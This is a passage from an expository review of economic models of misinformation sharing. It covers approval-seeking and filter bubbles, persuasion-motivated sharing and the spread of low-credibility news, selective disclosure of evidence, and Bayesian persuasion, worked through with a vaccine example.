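
The example uses a κ of 1/(2N), slightly above the paper's limit, which is 1/(3N) with these payoffs. Acemoglu and colleagues set the limit so that some users always prefer to ignore an article, despite the approval they could get by sharing it. At the limit, Ruth still gains by sharing among Ruths, but only about 0.02.

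### What homophily does

Comparing the two networks mixes up two changes, because Ruth has twice as many followers in the mixed one. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore define greater homophily as more links within groups and fewer between them, with everyone's expected number of links unchanged. Give Ruth N/2 followers in every case, and let a share h of them be Ruths who will reshare and the rest Toms who will dislike. Her payoff is

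−1/7 + (2h − 1)/4,

which is positive if h exceeds 11/14, or about 79 per cent. When homophily passes that point, the number of sharers can jump from zero to half the population, although nobody's opinion of the vaccine or of the article has changed.

Critics among a user's followers make her careful about what she shares, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the discipline effect. Homophily removes those critics. It also has a circulation effect, since an article that passes only among like-minded users never reaches the others. By the paper's second theorem, which effect is larger depends on the article's reliability. Greater homophily increases engagement, meaning the expected proportion of users who share the article, if reliability is below one level, and reduces it if reliability is above a second, higher level. Between the two levels, the theorem does not determine the direction.

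If an article is unreliable enough, everyone outside the most sympathetic group will dislike it, whatever the network looks like. Moving one of a sympathiser's links from an outsider to a fellow sympathiser then replaces a reader who is certain to dislike the article with one who might reshare it. This makes her more willing to share, and her fellow sympathisers become more willing too, because sharing is more rewarding when others are likely to reshare. Fewer of the article's possible paths also end at a hostile reader. But if the article is so bad that sympathisers ignore it even among themselves, homophily makes no difference.

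If an article is reliable enough, everyone shares it regardless of who is watching, so discipline no longer matters and engagement depends only on how many people the article can reach through the links. This circulation effect may be weak in practice unless homophily is almost complete, because one link between groups is enough to carry the article across. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, each well connected internally, and each possible link from the first group to the second exists with probability one in 1,000. There are 10,000 possible links, so the chance that none exists is about one in 22,000. If the probability of each link is instead one in 100,000, the article will usually fail to cross.

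### Divisive content and polarised beliefs

In this model, an article is more divisive if its message is more likely to match the state when it is truthful (higher p) or less likely to match it when it is misinformation (lower q). Ruth and Tom then draw more opposed conclusions from the same message. The vaccine article is highly divisive because truthful articles from the outlet always match the state (p = 1). If they matched it only three times in four, Ruth's estimate of the probability that this one is truthful would fall from 43 to 38 per cent, and Tom's would rise from 20 to 27 per cent. Ruth's gain from sharing among Ruths would fall from 0.11 to about 0.02.

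Polarisation moves people's priors further from one half in both directions. Acemoglu and colleagues found that divisiveness and polarisation both raise engagement if the article is unreliable and homophily is strong, and both lower engagement if the article is reliable and the groups are well mixed.

Both cases appear in the example if the priors move from ¼ and ¾ to 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose that only a quarter of the outlet's articles are truthful and that Ruths see only other Ruths. With a prior of ¾, Ruth would lose by sharing even if all the others shared. With a prior of 0.95 she would gain about 0.03, so polarisation increases sharing from nobody to half the population. Now suppose that half the articles are truthful and the two groups mix freely. With the original priors, everyone shares. With the polarised priors, Tom gives the article only a 9 per cent chance of being truthful and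 dislikes it, so only the Ruths share.

The result concerns how existing differences in belief affect sharing. It does not show that homophily drives beliefs further apart, and other models of approval-seeking suggest that it may not. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), users gain by posting an opinion more popular than their own. If many similar users do this, their real view disappears from the platform and they see more content they disagree with. Homophily can overturn the effect of this strategic posting on polarisation.

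### The network that maximises engagement

Acemoglu and colleagues next let the platform choose the network. For each article, the platform picks the first user to see it and sets the probability of every link to maximize the expected fraction of users who share the article. It can sort users into narrow bands of prior belief, and users know which network the platform has chosen. If several equilibria are possible, the one with the most sharing occurs.

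The platform's best choice of network follows from the complementarity. If nobody would dislike the article in a fully connected network, that network is optimal, because removing a link could only reduce reach and approval. If somebody would dislike it there, then some users would not share the article in any network. The platform loses nothing by cutting these users off, because they add nothing to engagement and their dislikes discourage others. It then links all the remaining users to one another. None of them dislikes the article in the resulting equilibrium, because each would share it in some network, and this one gives them at least as much approval and no more criticism.

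The platform therefore splits users into two groups with no links between them when an article's reliability is below a threshold, and links everyone to everyone when it is above. The user most strongly inclined towards L sees every article with the message L, however unreliable, but sees articles with the message R only if their reliability is above the threshold. If the platform can sort users only roughly, it may allow some links between the groups, though it still tends to favour homophily.

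The example's payoffs give the following results for the article saying "unsafe".

| Truthful fraction of the outlet's articles | Who shares if the groups are separate | Who shares if everyone is linked |
|---|---|---|
| below 29% | nobody | nobody |
| 29% to 40% | the Ruths | nobody |
| 40% to 43% | the Ruths | the Ruths |
| above 43% | the Ruths | everyone |

The platform gains by separating the groups only when the fraction is between 29 and 40 per cent. The filter bubble therefore helps doubtful articles but not the worst ones, which fail even among sympathisers. Between 40 and 43 per cent, the Ruths would share even in front of the Toms, so separation makes no difference to engagement.

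Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the threshold rises with polarisation and divisiveness, and conclude that the platform then creates more aggressive filter bubbles. In the example, moving the priors to 0.05 and 0.95 raises the threshold from 43 to 79 per cent. But the range in which separation increases sharing shifts from 29–40 per cent to 24–34 per cent without widening. Between 34 and 79 per cent, the Ruths are sure enough to share whether or not the Toms are watching. The platform would have a stronger motive to separate the groups if priors also varied within them, because hiding the critics would then lead some hesitant sympathisers to share.

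The result also depends on which equilibrium is assumed. If the Ruths were in the equilibrium where each expects the others to stay silent, a filter bubble would not benefit the platform with the example's reliability of one third.

### Do platforms want only engagement?

Acemoglu and colleagues justify the platform's aim by pointing to how it makes money. Advertising brought in around 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue from 2017 to 2019, and users who engage more see more advertisements. They say platforms had this aim before the public backlash over misinformation, and they assume a platform has no direct interest in whether content is truthful.

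Even a platform that aims only for engagement may count it differently. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts. For each post, the system predicts the probabilities that the viewer will reply, repost, like and so on, then takes a weighted sum of these probabilities. In the version X published in 2023, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. X cut the weight of a reply to 5 in August 2026.

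In the model, a critic only reduces engagement, but under X's formula a critic who replies can increase it. Suppose that Ruth has a 50 per cent chance of reposting the vaccine article and a 50 per cent chance of liking it, while Tom would never do either but has a 10 per cent chance of writing an angry reply. With the 2023 weights, the article scores 0.75 for Ruth and 1.35 for Tom, so the platform has more reason to show it to Tom. If only the reply weight changed, to 5, Tom's score would fall to 0.5. The platform's incentive to hide an article from its critics may therefore depend on the weight given to replies. Quieter forms of disapproval work more as the model assumes. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", which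 lets users teach the system what to leave out.

A study of engagement ranking on Twitter gives the model mixed support. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the recent ones, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This fits the prediction that engagement favours divisive content. However, users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the top tweets were less angry and partisan, but possibly more in line with the users' existing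 views. Engagement ranking may therefore create less of a filter bubble than users would choose for themselves.

A study of nearly 5,000 X users suggests that turning on the "For You" feed can shift political opinions towards conservatism, and that the shift lasts after users return to a chronological feed (Nature Asia, 2026). Two sealed groups, each seeing its own side's articles, would be more likely to move apart than to shift in the same direction.

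### Does the platform know users' priors, and build a network for each article?

X sorts users into fine-grained groups by interest and behaviour, not by what they believe about a particular fact. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the code that X released in 2025 assembles the "For You" feed. One component groups some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and the system uses the similarity between a viewer and a post both to find posts and to rank them. The code can also label each post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The released code does not use this label for ranking, although the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer. X did not release the ranking models, so outsiders cannot check what they infer about a viewer's politics.

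A platform may not need to know people's priors, however. In the model, priors matter to the platform only because they predict who will share or dislike an article. A system trained on past behaviour can learn that people like Tom do not repost articles like this one, even if it does not estimate what Tom thinks about vaccines.

Assuming a separate network for each article is partly realistic. X scores each post separately for each viewer, so two articles from the same account can reach quite different audiences. But the links do not all change from one article to the next. In the 2023 version that Li and Gao describe, about half of the posts considered for a viewer came from accounts the viewer followed. In the 2025 code, the default setting multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, though Bekavac and Mayer note that X may use a different value in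 practice.

The platform in the model hides the article from Tom because his dislike would discourage Ruth, whereas X's formula adds up each viewer's predicted reactions separately. It would keep the article from Tom if he was unlikely to engage, but it has no term for the effect of his presence on Ruth. Such a system could still separate the two groups because people mostly engage with what they agree with, but not for the reason in the theorem. Li and Gao make a related criticism, that models of this kind treat the algorithm as an abstract policy and so cannot be used to identify which part of a real recommender system spreads misinformation.

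The discipline effect could explain one pattern in Li and Gao's data. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement when the tweet linked to a low-credibility site and 46 per cent when it linked to a high-credibility one. Unreliable articles would draw fewer objections if they circulated mainly among sympathisers. But many replies are friendly, and Li and Gao offer the simpler explanation that people react to low-credibility content quickly rather than with considered responses.

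The discipline effect also requires users to know roughly who will see what they share. If the platform secretly removed the Toms from Ruth's audience, she would still expect their dislikes and stay silent. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about what users know. In its model, a platform decides who sees which posts, and users want to act in line with both their own leanings and other people's actions. Users see how many people read each post, but they cannot see the network and draw no conclusions from how the platform selected their feeds. Under these assumptions, separating the two types of user does not always produce the most polarised behaviour, measured by how widely people's actions differ. Separation makes each group more uniform internally, and in some cases actions differ more when each type sees only the other type's posts.

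Real users probably fall between these assumptions. Ruth cannot read X's ranking models, but she can remember how people reacted the last time she shared something similar. If nobody objected, she may conclude that few Toms are watching. A filter bubble could then gradually loosen her standards, after she has tested them on a few doubtful articles.

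## What spreads when people share in order to persuade?

People who share news to change their followers' minds gain little from a story that their followers already know or would disregard. Hsu and colleagues built two models on this motive. *Misinformation, Persuasion, and News Media on Social Networks*, Hsu's 2022 doctoral thesis, presents both. In the first model, a person wants her followers' beliefs to be close to her own. In the second, which appeared as a journal article in 2025, she wants them to vote as she does. In both models, sharing reduces her utility by a fixed amount, and approval is not a motive.

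The state in these models is a number instead of a yes or no. In the vaccine example, let a positive number mean that the vaccine is unsafe and a negative number that it is safe, with larger numbers for greater danger or greater safety. A person's prior is a bell curve centred on her best guess, μ. People have different best guesses, but they are all equally unsure. A news item reports a number x, which is the true state plus a random error. Anyone who reads it moves her best guess to

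βx + (1 − β)μ,

where β is the credibility of the news, from 0 to 1. Credibility depends on how large the source's errors tend to be compared with the reader's own uncertainty. It is ½ if the two have the same variance and 1 if the source never errs. Someone with a best guess of 1 who reads a report of 2 with credibility ½ moves to 1.5. People who do not see the news keep their priors.

### Bringing followers closer to one's own view

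In the first model, a person compares her new best guess with those of her followers and measures each gap by its square. She knows only the average prior in the population and its variance, v. Let a be the distance of her own prior from the average, and s the distance of the news from the average. Both are positive in one direction and negative in the other. For each follower who would otherwise miss the news, sharing it brings her an expected gain of

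2β(1 − β)as + β²s² + β(2 − β)v.

The first term is agreement, which is positive if her belief and the news lie on the same side of the average prior belief. The second is surprise, which grows with the distance between the news and that average, and is the same for every sharer. The third is the reduction in disagreement among her followers. They all move towards the same number, so the variance of their beliefs shrinks from v to (1 − β)²v. This helps her whatever her own view, because the gaps are squared, so she does worse when her followers' beliefs are more spread out.

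She shares if this gain, multiplied by the fraction of her followers who have not yet received the news, is at least the cost of sharing. The table shows the gain for four people when credibility is ½, the variance of priors is 1, and the news is 2 above the average prior. All beliefs are measured relative to that average.

| Her prior | Her belief after the news | Agreement | Surprise | Narrowing | Total gain |
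|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

If sharing costs 1 and none of their followers has the news yet, the person with a prior of −0.5 shares it, although it contradicts what she thought, because it has moved her to 0.75. Her followers are at 0 on average, and the news would bring them to 1, which is closer to her new position. The person with a prior of −1.5 would share only if the cost were close to zero. The news would move her followers' average from 0.25 below her to 0.75 above her, so she gains only because they would disagree less with one another. The person with a prior of −2 would not share the news even at no cost.

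People in this model therefore share unwelcome news if it has persuaded them too. Someone who dismissed the news entirely would not have this reason to share it, but the model excludes that case by assuming that everyone gives the news the same credibility weight.

Surprise affects sharing in two ways, because s also multiplies the agreement term. With the same numbers, a cost of 1 and priors that follow a bell curve, 77 per cent of early readers share news that is 2 above the average prior, half share news that is 1 above, and 3 per cent share news that is ¼ above. By the usual rule, news that is 2 above can start a cascade if the people it reaches have more than 1.3 followers on average, whereas news that is ¼ above needs about 33. News that exactly matches the average prior brings only the 0.75 from narrowing, which is less than the cost, so nobody shares it.

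Sharing becomes less attractive as the news spreads. Once half of a typical person's followers have the news, she needs a gain of 2 for each of the others for sharing to be worthwhile, and the proportion of readers who share the first item falls from 77 to 40 per cent. People in this model consider only how far the news has already spread, not whether their followers will later receive it from someone else.

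### Why the truth may fail to spread in a wise crowd

If news is fully credible, all readers end up with the same belief, x, so the agreement term disappears and everyone gains s² + v by sharing. Early readers therefore either all share the news or all ignore it, whatever their priors.

The 2019 version by Hsu and colleagues also counts differences in how sure people are of their beliefs. A person who has read fully credible news is certain, and she gains by making her followers certain too. In their example, this adds 9 to her gain from sharing, the variance of priors adds 1, and she shares only if the total exceeds 11. If the average prior is exactly right, surprise adds nothing on average, so the gain is 10 and the truth does not spread. If the average prior is wrong by 2, surprise adds 4, so the gain is 14 and everyone who reads the truth shares it at first.

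A less credible source sometimes misses the truth by enough to surprise even people whose average prior is right. So when the average prior is right and sharing costs 11, a source that makes errors is the most likely to start a cascade. When the average prior is wrong by 2, a source that never errs is the most likely to start one. When sharing costs less than 10, even an unsurprising truth spreads, because people gain enough from making their followers more certain and more alike.

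The thesis version leaves out the gain from certainty, so true news spreads only if the cost of sharing is lower or the news is more surprising than in the other version. Both versions link the spread of false news to the wisdom of the crowd, but the link depends on assuming that people don't want to confirm what others already think. A person who enjoyed reminding her followers that they were right would share true news that didn't surprise them.

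### Sharing to win votes

In the second model, people vote +1 or −1 at the end. In the vaccine example, +1 is a vote to withdraw the vaccine and −1 is a vote to keep it. A person votes +1 if her best guess about the state is positive. She wants her followers to vote the same way, and cares more about this the further her best guess is from zero. Switching a follower's vote from −1 to +1 raises it by 2, so the switch is worth twice her best guess to her.

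She can take credit only for followers whose votes the news would switch and who would not receive it from anyone else. If q is the fraction of the population that the news finally reaches, a follower has a chance of 1 − q of not getting it from others. If the news favours her side, she therefore shares it when

2 × (strength of her belief) × (share of followers whose vote it would switch) × (1 − q) ≥ C,

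where strength of belief is the distance of her best guess from zero after reading the news, and C is the cost. If the news would switch votes against her side, she keeps quiet.

People in this model think about the final reach of the news, but that reach depends on how many of them share it. Let λ be the connectivity and P the proportion of recipients who share. On average, λ people are in a position to pass the news to any given person. A fraction q of them receive it, and a fraction P of those share it, so on average qλP of them send it to her. If links form at random, the chance that none does is exp(−qλP), and therefore

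q = 1 − exp(−qλP).

In equilibrium, people's decisions produce the same q that they expected when deciding. The news takes off from a few initial readers only if λP is greater than 1 when hardly anyone has it.

Suppose that sharing has a cost of 1, priors follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, and a fully credible report gives a value of 2. Everyone who reads it moves to 2. Half of all followers started below zero and would switch their votes, so sharing is worth 2 × 2 × ½ × (1 − q), or 2(1 − q), where q is the fraction of people the news reaches. The first readers therefore gain 2 for a cost of 1. If connectivity is 3 and every reader shared, the news would reach 94 per cent of people and each share would be worth only 0.12. In equilibrium, 46 per cent of recipients share and the news reaches half the population, at which point a share is worth its cost.

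In the voting model, each person who shares leaves fewer followers for others to persuade, so a higher expected reach always discourages sharing. Sharing decisions are therefore strategic substitutes, and only one positive reach can satisfy the equation. In the approval model they were complements, which could produce two equilibria.

Substitution also partly cancels changes in the network. If connectivity fell from 3 to 2, the proportion of recipients who share the fully credible report would rise from 46 to 69 per cent, and the report would still reach half the population. The other half never sees it because each reader relies on others to share it. Half of the people who miss the report started below zero, and they still vote the wrong way.

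### When less credible news reaches more people

Now suppose the reported value is 0.9. If the report is fully credible, sharing it is worth at most 2 × 0.9 × ½ = 0.9. This is less than the cost, so nobody shares it, however well connected the network is.

If the same report has credibility ½, it switches fewer votes. A follower's vote changes only if her prior was between −0.9 and 0, as it is for 32 per cent of people. But readers now end up with different beliefs instead of all moving to 0.9. Someone with a prior of 3 moves to 1.95, and sharing is worth 2 × 1.95 × 0.32 to her, or about 1.2. Early on, the 1.2 per cent of people with priors above about 2.27 share the report. It takes off once connectivity exceeds about 85, and at a connectivity of 1,000 it reaches about 20 per cent of people.

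The next table gives the final reach of four reports, all with a sharing cost of 1 and the same priors.

| Connectivity | Report of 2, fully credible | Report of 2, credibility ½ | Report of 0.9, fully credible | Report of 0.9, credibility ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 47% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 53% | 0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 58% | 0 | 20% |

Fully credible news spreads further in sparse networks because it persuades more people and most readers are willing to share it. But it reaches no more than half the population, because its readers all end up with the same belief and lose interest in sharing at the same point. Less credible news leaves readers with different beliefs, so the most committed keep sharing after others have stopped. If they have enough followers, they can spread it further.

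Hsu and colleagues call the point at which less credible news can overtake fully credible news the connectivity limit. For the report of 2, the limit follows from the equation. Once the news has reached half the population, sharing is worthwhile only for people whose belief is at least 2. If the report is slightly less than fully credible, only people whose priors were already at least 2 meet this condition, about 2.3 per cent of the population. Reaching more than half the population then requires a connectivity of ln 2 / (½ × 0.023), or about 61. A report of credibility ½ requires about 97 because it also switches fewer votes.

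For the report of 0.9, the limit is about 11, well below the 85 required for news with a credibility of ½. News with a credibility of about ¾ does best in this case. It still persuades nearly all followers whose priors were below zero, and it leaves the most committed readers with stronger beliefs than a fully credible report would.

The result depends on news being able to moderate the views of people who agree with its general direction. Someone who thought the vaccine's danger was 3 becomes less worried after a fully credible report puts it at 0.9. If she doubts the report, she stays more worried and has a stronger reason to share it. This moderating effect makes sense for a story that estimates how often a side effect occurs, but not for one that says only that the vaccine is unsafe. In Ruth's world, where the vaccine is either safe or unsafe, an article saying "unsafe" always strengthens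 her belief that it is unsafe. A more credible article strengthens that belief more and would also change more votes. If people there shared by the same rule, a less credible article could never overtake a fully credible one with the same message.

The numbers also depend heavily on a few people with extreme priors. At a connectivity of 1,000, only about one recipient in 900 shares the report of 0.9 with credibility ½, and everyone who shares it has a prior above 3. If all priors were between −2 and 2, this report would not spread at any connectivity.

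Another important assumption is that people care about the proportion of their followers they persuade, not the number. A person with 1,000 followers therefore has no more reason to share than a person with ten. If she added up the gains from all her followers, the fully credible report of 0.9 would be worth 900 to an early reader with 1,000 followers, and a cost of 1 would hardly deter her. This alternative is at least as plausible for people who want to affect an election, because the cost of sharing is the same for any size of audience.

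### Polarisation and diversity within groups

Polarisation lowers the connectivity limit. Hsu and colleagues describe a population of two parties whose average priors lie on opposite sides of zero. Moving the parties apart puts more people at the extremes, and people at the extremes carry less-credible news further.

Diversity within each party can raise or lower the limit. With the same report of 2, a cost of 1 and two parties of equal size, less credible news can overtake the fully credible report if people with priors above 2 have enough followers. This condition gives the limits below.

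| Average priors of the two parties | Standard deviation within each party | People with priors above 2 | Connectivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 122 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.9% | 17 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 15.4% | 9 |
| −2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 48.9% | 2.8 |
| −2.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 34.6% | 4.0 |

When the parties' averages are at 1.5, more diversity moves some supporters above 2 and lowers the limit. When the averages are at 2.5, almost all supporters on the positive side are already above 2, so more diversity moves some of them below it and raises the limit. But the limit falls again if diversity becomes large enough. At a standard deviation of 10, it is 3.3, because many people from the opposing party also have priors above 2.

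Opinions become more spread out overall when parties move further apart or when views within each party become more varied, but only the first change reliably helps less credible news. A measure of polarisation that records only the overall spread of opinions would not distinguish between the two.

### Low credibility is not the same as falsity

In these models, credibility is how much readers trust the source, while falsity is the gap between a report and the true state. If the true state is 0.9, both versions of the report of 0.9 are exactly right. At a connectivity of 1,000, the less credible version reaches a fifth of the population and the fully credible one reaches nobody, so the difference in spread comes from readers' trust rather than from accuracy.

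False news can also gain an advantage because errors create surprise. Suppose that the true state is 0.9, connectivity is 3, and the cost of sharing is 1. A source that never errs always reports 0.9, and its report never spreads. If a source has credibility ½ and its errors have a standard deviation of 1, its reports vary, and they spread only if they are above about 1.75 or below about −1.75. This happens about one time in five, and every report that spreads is wrong by at least 0.85.

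Under these conditions, most of the unreliable source's stories do not spread, and those that do all exaggerate the truth or point the wrong way. Someone who looked only at widely shared stories would therefore overestimate the source's error. True stories can also spread widely if they are surprising. If the true state were 2.5, for example, a fully credible report of it would reach 60 per cent of the population.

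Hsu and colleagues present their results as a theoretical foundation for the observation that low-credibility and false information spreads faster and more widely on social networks. The connectivity limit supports only the claim that low-credibility information spreads more widely, because it concerns the final size of a cascade rather than its speed and compares reports that differ in credibility rather than truth. To apply it to false stories, a researcher would need to show that readers trusted them less than the true stories that spread less widely.

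### What if people disagree about credibility?

In these models, people can disagree about the vaccine but must agree on how much to trust a news item. This is a strong assumption, since Tom had good reason to trust the "unsafe" article less than Ruth did.

Disagreement about credibility can stop a cascade by making opponents harder to persuade. If people with priors below zero give the earlier report of 0.9 a weight of only ¼, while everyone else still gives it ½, it changes the votes only of people who started between −0.3 and 0. The share of followers it can switch falls from 32 to 12 per cent. With a sharing cost of 1, a sympathetic reader would then need a prior of about 7.6 to find sharing worthwhile. Practically nobody has one, so the report no longer spreads at any realistic connectivity.

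The same kind of distrust has little effect on a more surprising report. If sympathisers treat the report of 2 as fully credible and opponents give it a weight of ½, it still switches 48 per cent of votes, because only opponents with priors below −2 resist. At a connectivity of 3, its reach falls from 50 to about 48 per cent. Persuasion can therefore explain the spread of mildly surprising news only if people on the other side find it believable. When they don't, people need another motive to share it widely, such as approval from those who already agree.

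In *News We Like to Share*, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2017) had laboratory participants share signals over a network before voting between candidates, with no real political content. Participants shared signals that favoured their own candidate more often than unfavourable ones, which fits a wish to win votes. Those who received the signals took them at face value and did not allow for some sources being more informative than others. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, the credibility weight hardly varies between sources, and a less reliable source is almost as persuasive as a more reliable one.

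### What can people learn from silence?

In both models, a person who receives no news keeps her prior. But if people share only surprising news, she could infer from hearing nothing that there is either no news or only unremarkable news. Hsu and colleagues recognised this issue in 2019 and also considered fully strategic people, who update their beliefs when they receive no news.

Ignoring silence does little harm if people seldom have reason to expect news. It does more harm when they know that an inquiry is about to report, or that their friends follow the subject closely. Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants knew that others might hold signals, but still failed to correct for which signals the others chose to reveal. Their behaviour supports the simple assumption in Hsu and colleagues' models better than it supports perfect inference.

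Gieczewski takes the opposite approach and makes silence informative. In his model, published in 2022, people hold evidence that they can hide but not fake. If the evidence is about a vaccine, the state runs from −1 (completely safe) to 1 (very dangerous). Each person chooses how cautious to be. Her ideal level of caution is the state plus a personal bias, and she wants everyone else to choose that level too. Her loss from another person's choice is the square of its distance from her ideal. People start with the same prior, centred on zero, and there is some chance that nobody has any evidence, so a person who stays silent may know nothing.

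Suppose a person with evidence of danger considers only how sharing it would affect one neighbour. If he is less cautious than she is, she shares it to make him more cautious. She also shares it if he is somewhat more cautious than she is, because without it he could fall further short of the caution she wants than he would exceed it with the evidence. She shares the evidence exactly when his bias towards caution exceeds hers by less than half the gap between the true state and what he would believe without the evidence. For example, if the state is 1 and he would otherwise believe it is about 0, she tells him if his bias is less than ½ above hers.

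People who think further ahead may keep quiet even when this condition holds. Suppose three people in a line have biases of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the first has evidence that the state is 1 and wants everyone to choose a caution level of 1. Telling the second person would raise his caution from 0.4 to 1.4, which is closer to 1. But he would then tell the third person, whose caution would rise from 0.8 to 1.8. The first person's total loss, measured as the sum of squared distances from 1, would double from 0.4 to 0.8, so she tells nobody.

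Thinking ahead can also make people share more. If someone with a bias of 1 can reach a person with a bias of 0 only through a neighbour with a bias of 1.6, she tells the neighbour. She would prefer him not to know, but she gains much more when he passes the evidence on than she loses by telling him.

In Gieczewski's model, a densely linked network usually offers other routes to a distant person. People therefore rarely need to go through someone they would rather not tell, and the fear that evidence will be passed on to the wrong people outweighs the benefit of using an intermediary. As a result, the population splits into like-minded groups, and evidence of danger passes only to less cautious groups while evidence of safety passes only to more cautious ones. If biases are spread evenly over a range of 4, there are about four groups. Gieczewski calculates that for 320 million people linked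 at random, an average of 404 contacts would almost always make the network dense enough for this result. He compares this with an average of 338 friends for American Facebook users, and notes that fewer contacts would be needed if people tend to link with others like themselves (homophily).

In these groups, a cautious person is most likely to receive evidence that the vaccine is safe, because less cautious people want to calm her down. If she hears nothing, she takes this as a sign that the vaccine is dangerous, since others would probably have told her if it were safe. A less cautious person draws the opposite conclusion from silence. Their beliefs move apart without either seeing one-sided evidence, unlike in the usual picture of an echo chamber.

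This explains why evidence of a moderate state can reach everyone in Gieczewski's model while extreme evidence often doesn't. After a long silence, the most cautious people believe the state is above the middle and the least cautious believe it is below. Evidence that it lies in between moves both groups towards the middle, and someone is always willing to share it with them. Evidence that the vaccine is extremely dangerous would make everybody more cautious, so people who already find others too cautious withhold it. In one case where people's biases are far apart and there is a 75 per cent chance that somebody starts with evidence, evidence of a state above 0.6 reaches nobody more cautious than the most cautious person who had it at the start.

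Surprising news and extreme evidence both change people's beliefs a lot. This makes surprising news more likely to spread in Hsu and colleagues' models, but it stops extreme evidence from spreading in Gieczewski's. The outcomes differ because people in the first set of models disagree only in their priors, while those in Gieczewski's have different aims. Fully credible news removes a disagreement over priors, so a reader who has accepted it wants others to accept it too, and only the cost of sharing deters her. Even proof does not remove a difference in aims. Someone who finds her neighbour too cautious will still find him too cautious after both have seen the evidence.

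Sharing also depends on whether people can choose who receives a message. In Hsu and colleagues' models, a user shares with all her followers at once, as on X, whereas people in Gieczewski's model can choose whom to tell. Gieczewski suggests that without this choice, short-sighted people with mostly like-minded contacts would share more, because they would no longer hide evidence from the few who disagree. People who think ahead might share less, for fear that the evidence would reach the wrong group.

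Before anyone knows what the evidence will show, everybody in his model would be better off if all could commit to sharing more. Keeping a neighbour ignorant may make his choice more convenient for others when the vaccine is dangerous, but it also leaves him ignorant when the vaccine is safe. His caution is the same on average but fits the facts less well. Once a person has the evidence, though, she knows whether the vaccine is dangerous and has a reason to withhold what she has learned.

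Similar selective disclosure can affect which news outlet people choose. In another part of the thesis, Hsu models two opposed outlets that can verify news and then decide whether to publish it. Readers with moderate priors subscribe to the outlet that leans against them, while those with extreme priors choose the one that shares their view. A moderate may learn more from the opposing outlet because it has a strong incentive to publish news that could change her mind.

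If people in Gieczewski's model instead ignored silence, as Pogorelskiy and Shum's participants did, those without evidence would all keep their original belief. The beliefs of cautious and less cautious people would no longer diverge, and the range of moderate states that everyone wants to reveal would disappear. A high chance that somebody has evidence would also no longer help the truth come out. In the model, it helps by making silence suspicious, which encourages people to share more, until almost everyone learns the state.

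## When does a campaign gain by relying on people to relay its message?

A campaign that depends on word of mouth can spread only messages that people are willing to pass on, and it has little control over who hears them. A public announcement avoids both problems, and in theory it usually serves the campaign at least as well. The sender in this theory is outside the network, unlike the biased agents in Bloch and colleagues' model. It decides how to gather and release evidence before knowing what the evidence will show.

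### Persuading someone who knows your aim

The theory starts with a single listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender can often gain by giving her information, even if she updates by Bayes' rule and knows that he wants to sway her. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. Both put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the full result.

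Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting each of them, and in the model an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

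Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to her prior, which is a 30 per cent chance of guilt. They do, because she thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely in 60 per cent of cases and is certain of innocence in the other 40 per cent. The prosecutor gains because she would otherwise have acquitted everyone, so he loses no convictions by making her surer of innocence in some cases.

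All this depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot hide or change the result once he knows it. If he could, he would report guilt every time, and the judge would ignore him.

### A public announcement or word of mouth?

Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, extends this to a large population with different priors. The sender wants everyone to take some action, such as getting vaccinated. Believers would act without further news, but sceptics would not. With a public signal, everyone sees the same message. With a network signal, the sender gives the message to a few chosen people, called seeds. Anyone who receives it passes it to all her neighbours, but only if it persuades her to act. Zhang defends this rule with evidence that people who took up microfinance were more likely to tell their neighbours about it. People in Zhang's model do not share in order to persuade,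 whereas those in Hsu and colleagues' models do.

In a simple example, half the population are believers who, like Tom, have a prior of ¾ that the vaccine is safe, and half are sceptics who, like Ruth, have a prior of ¼. People get vaccinated if they think the vaccine is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The manufacturer's own prior is ½.

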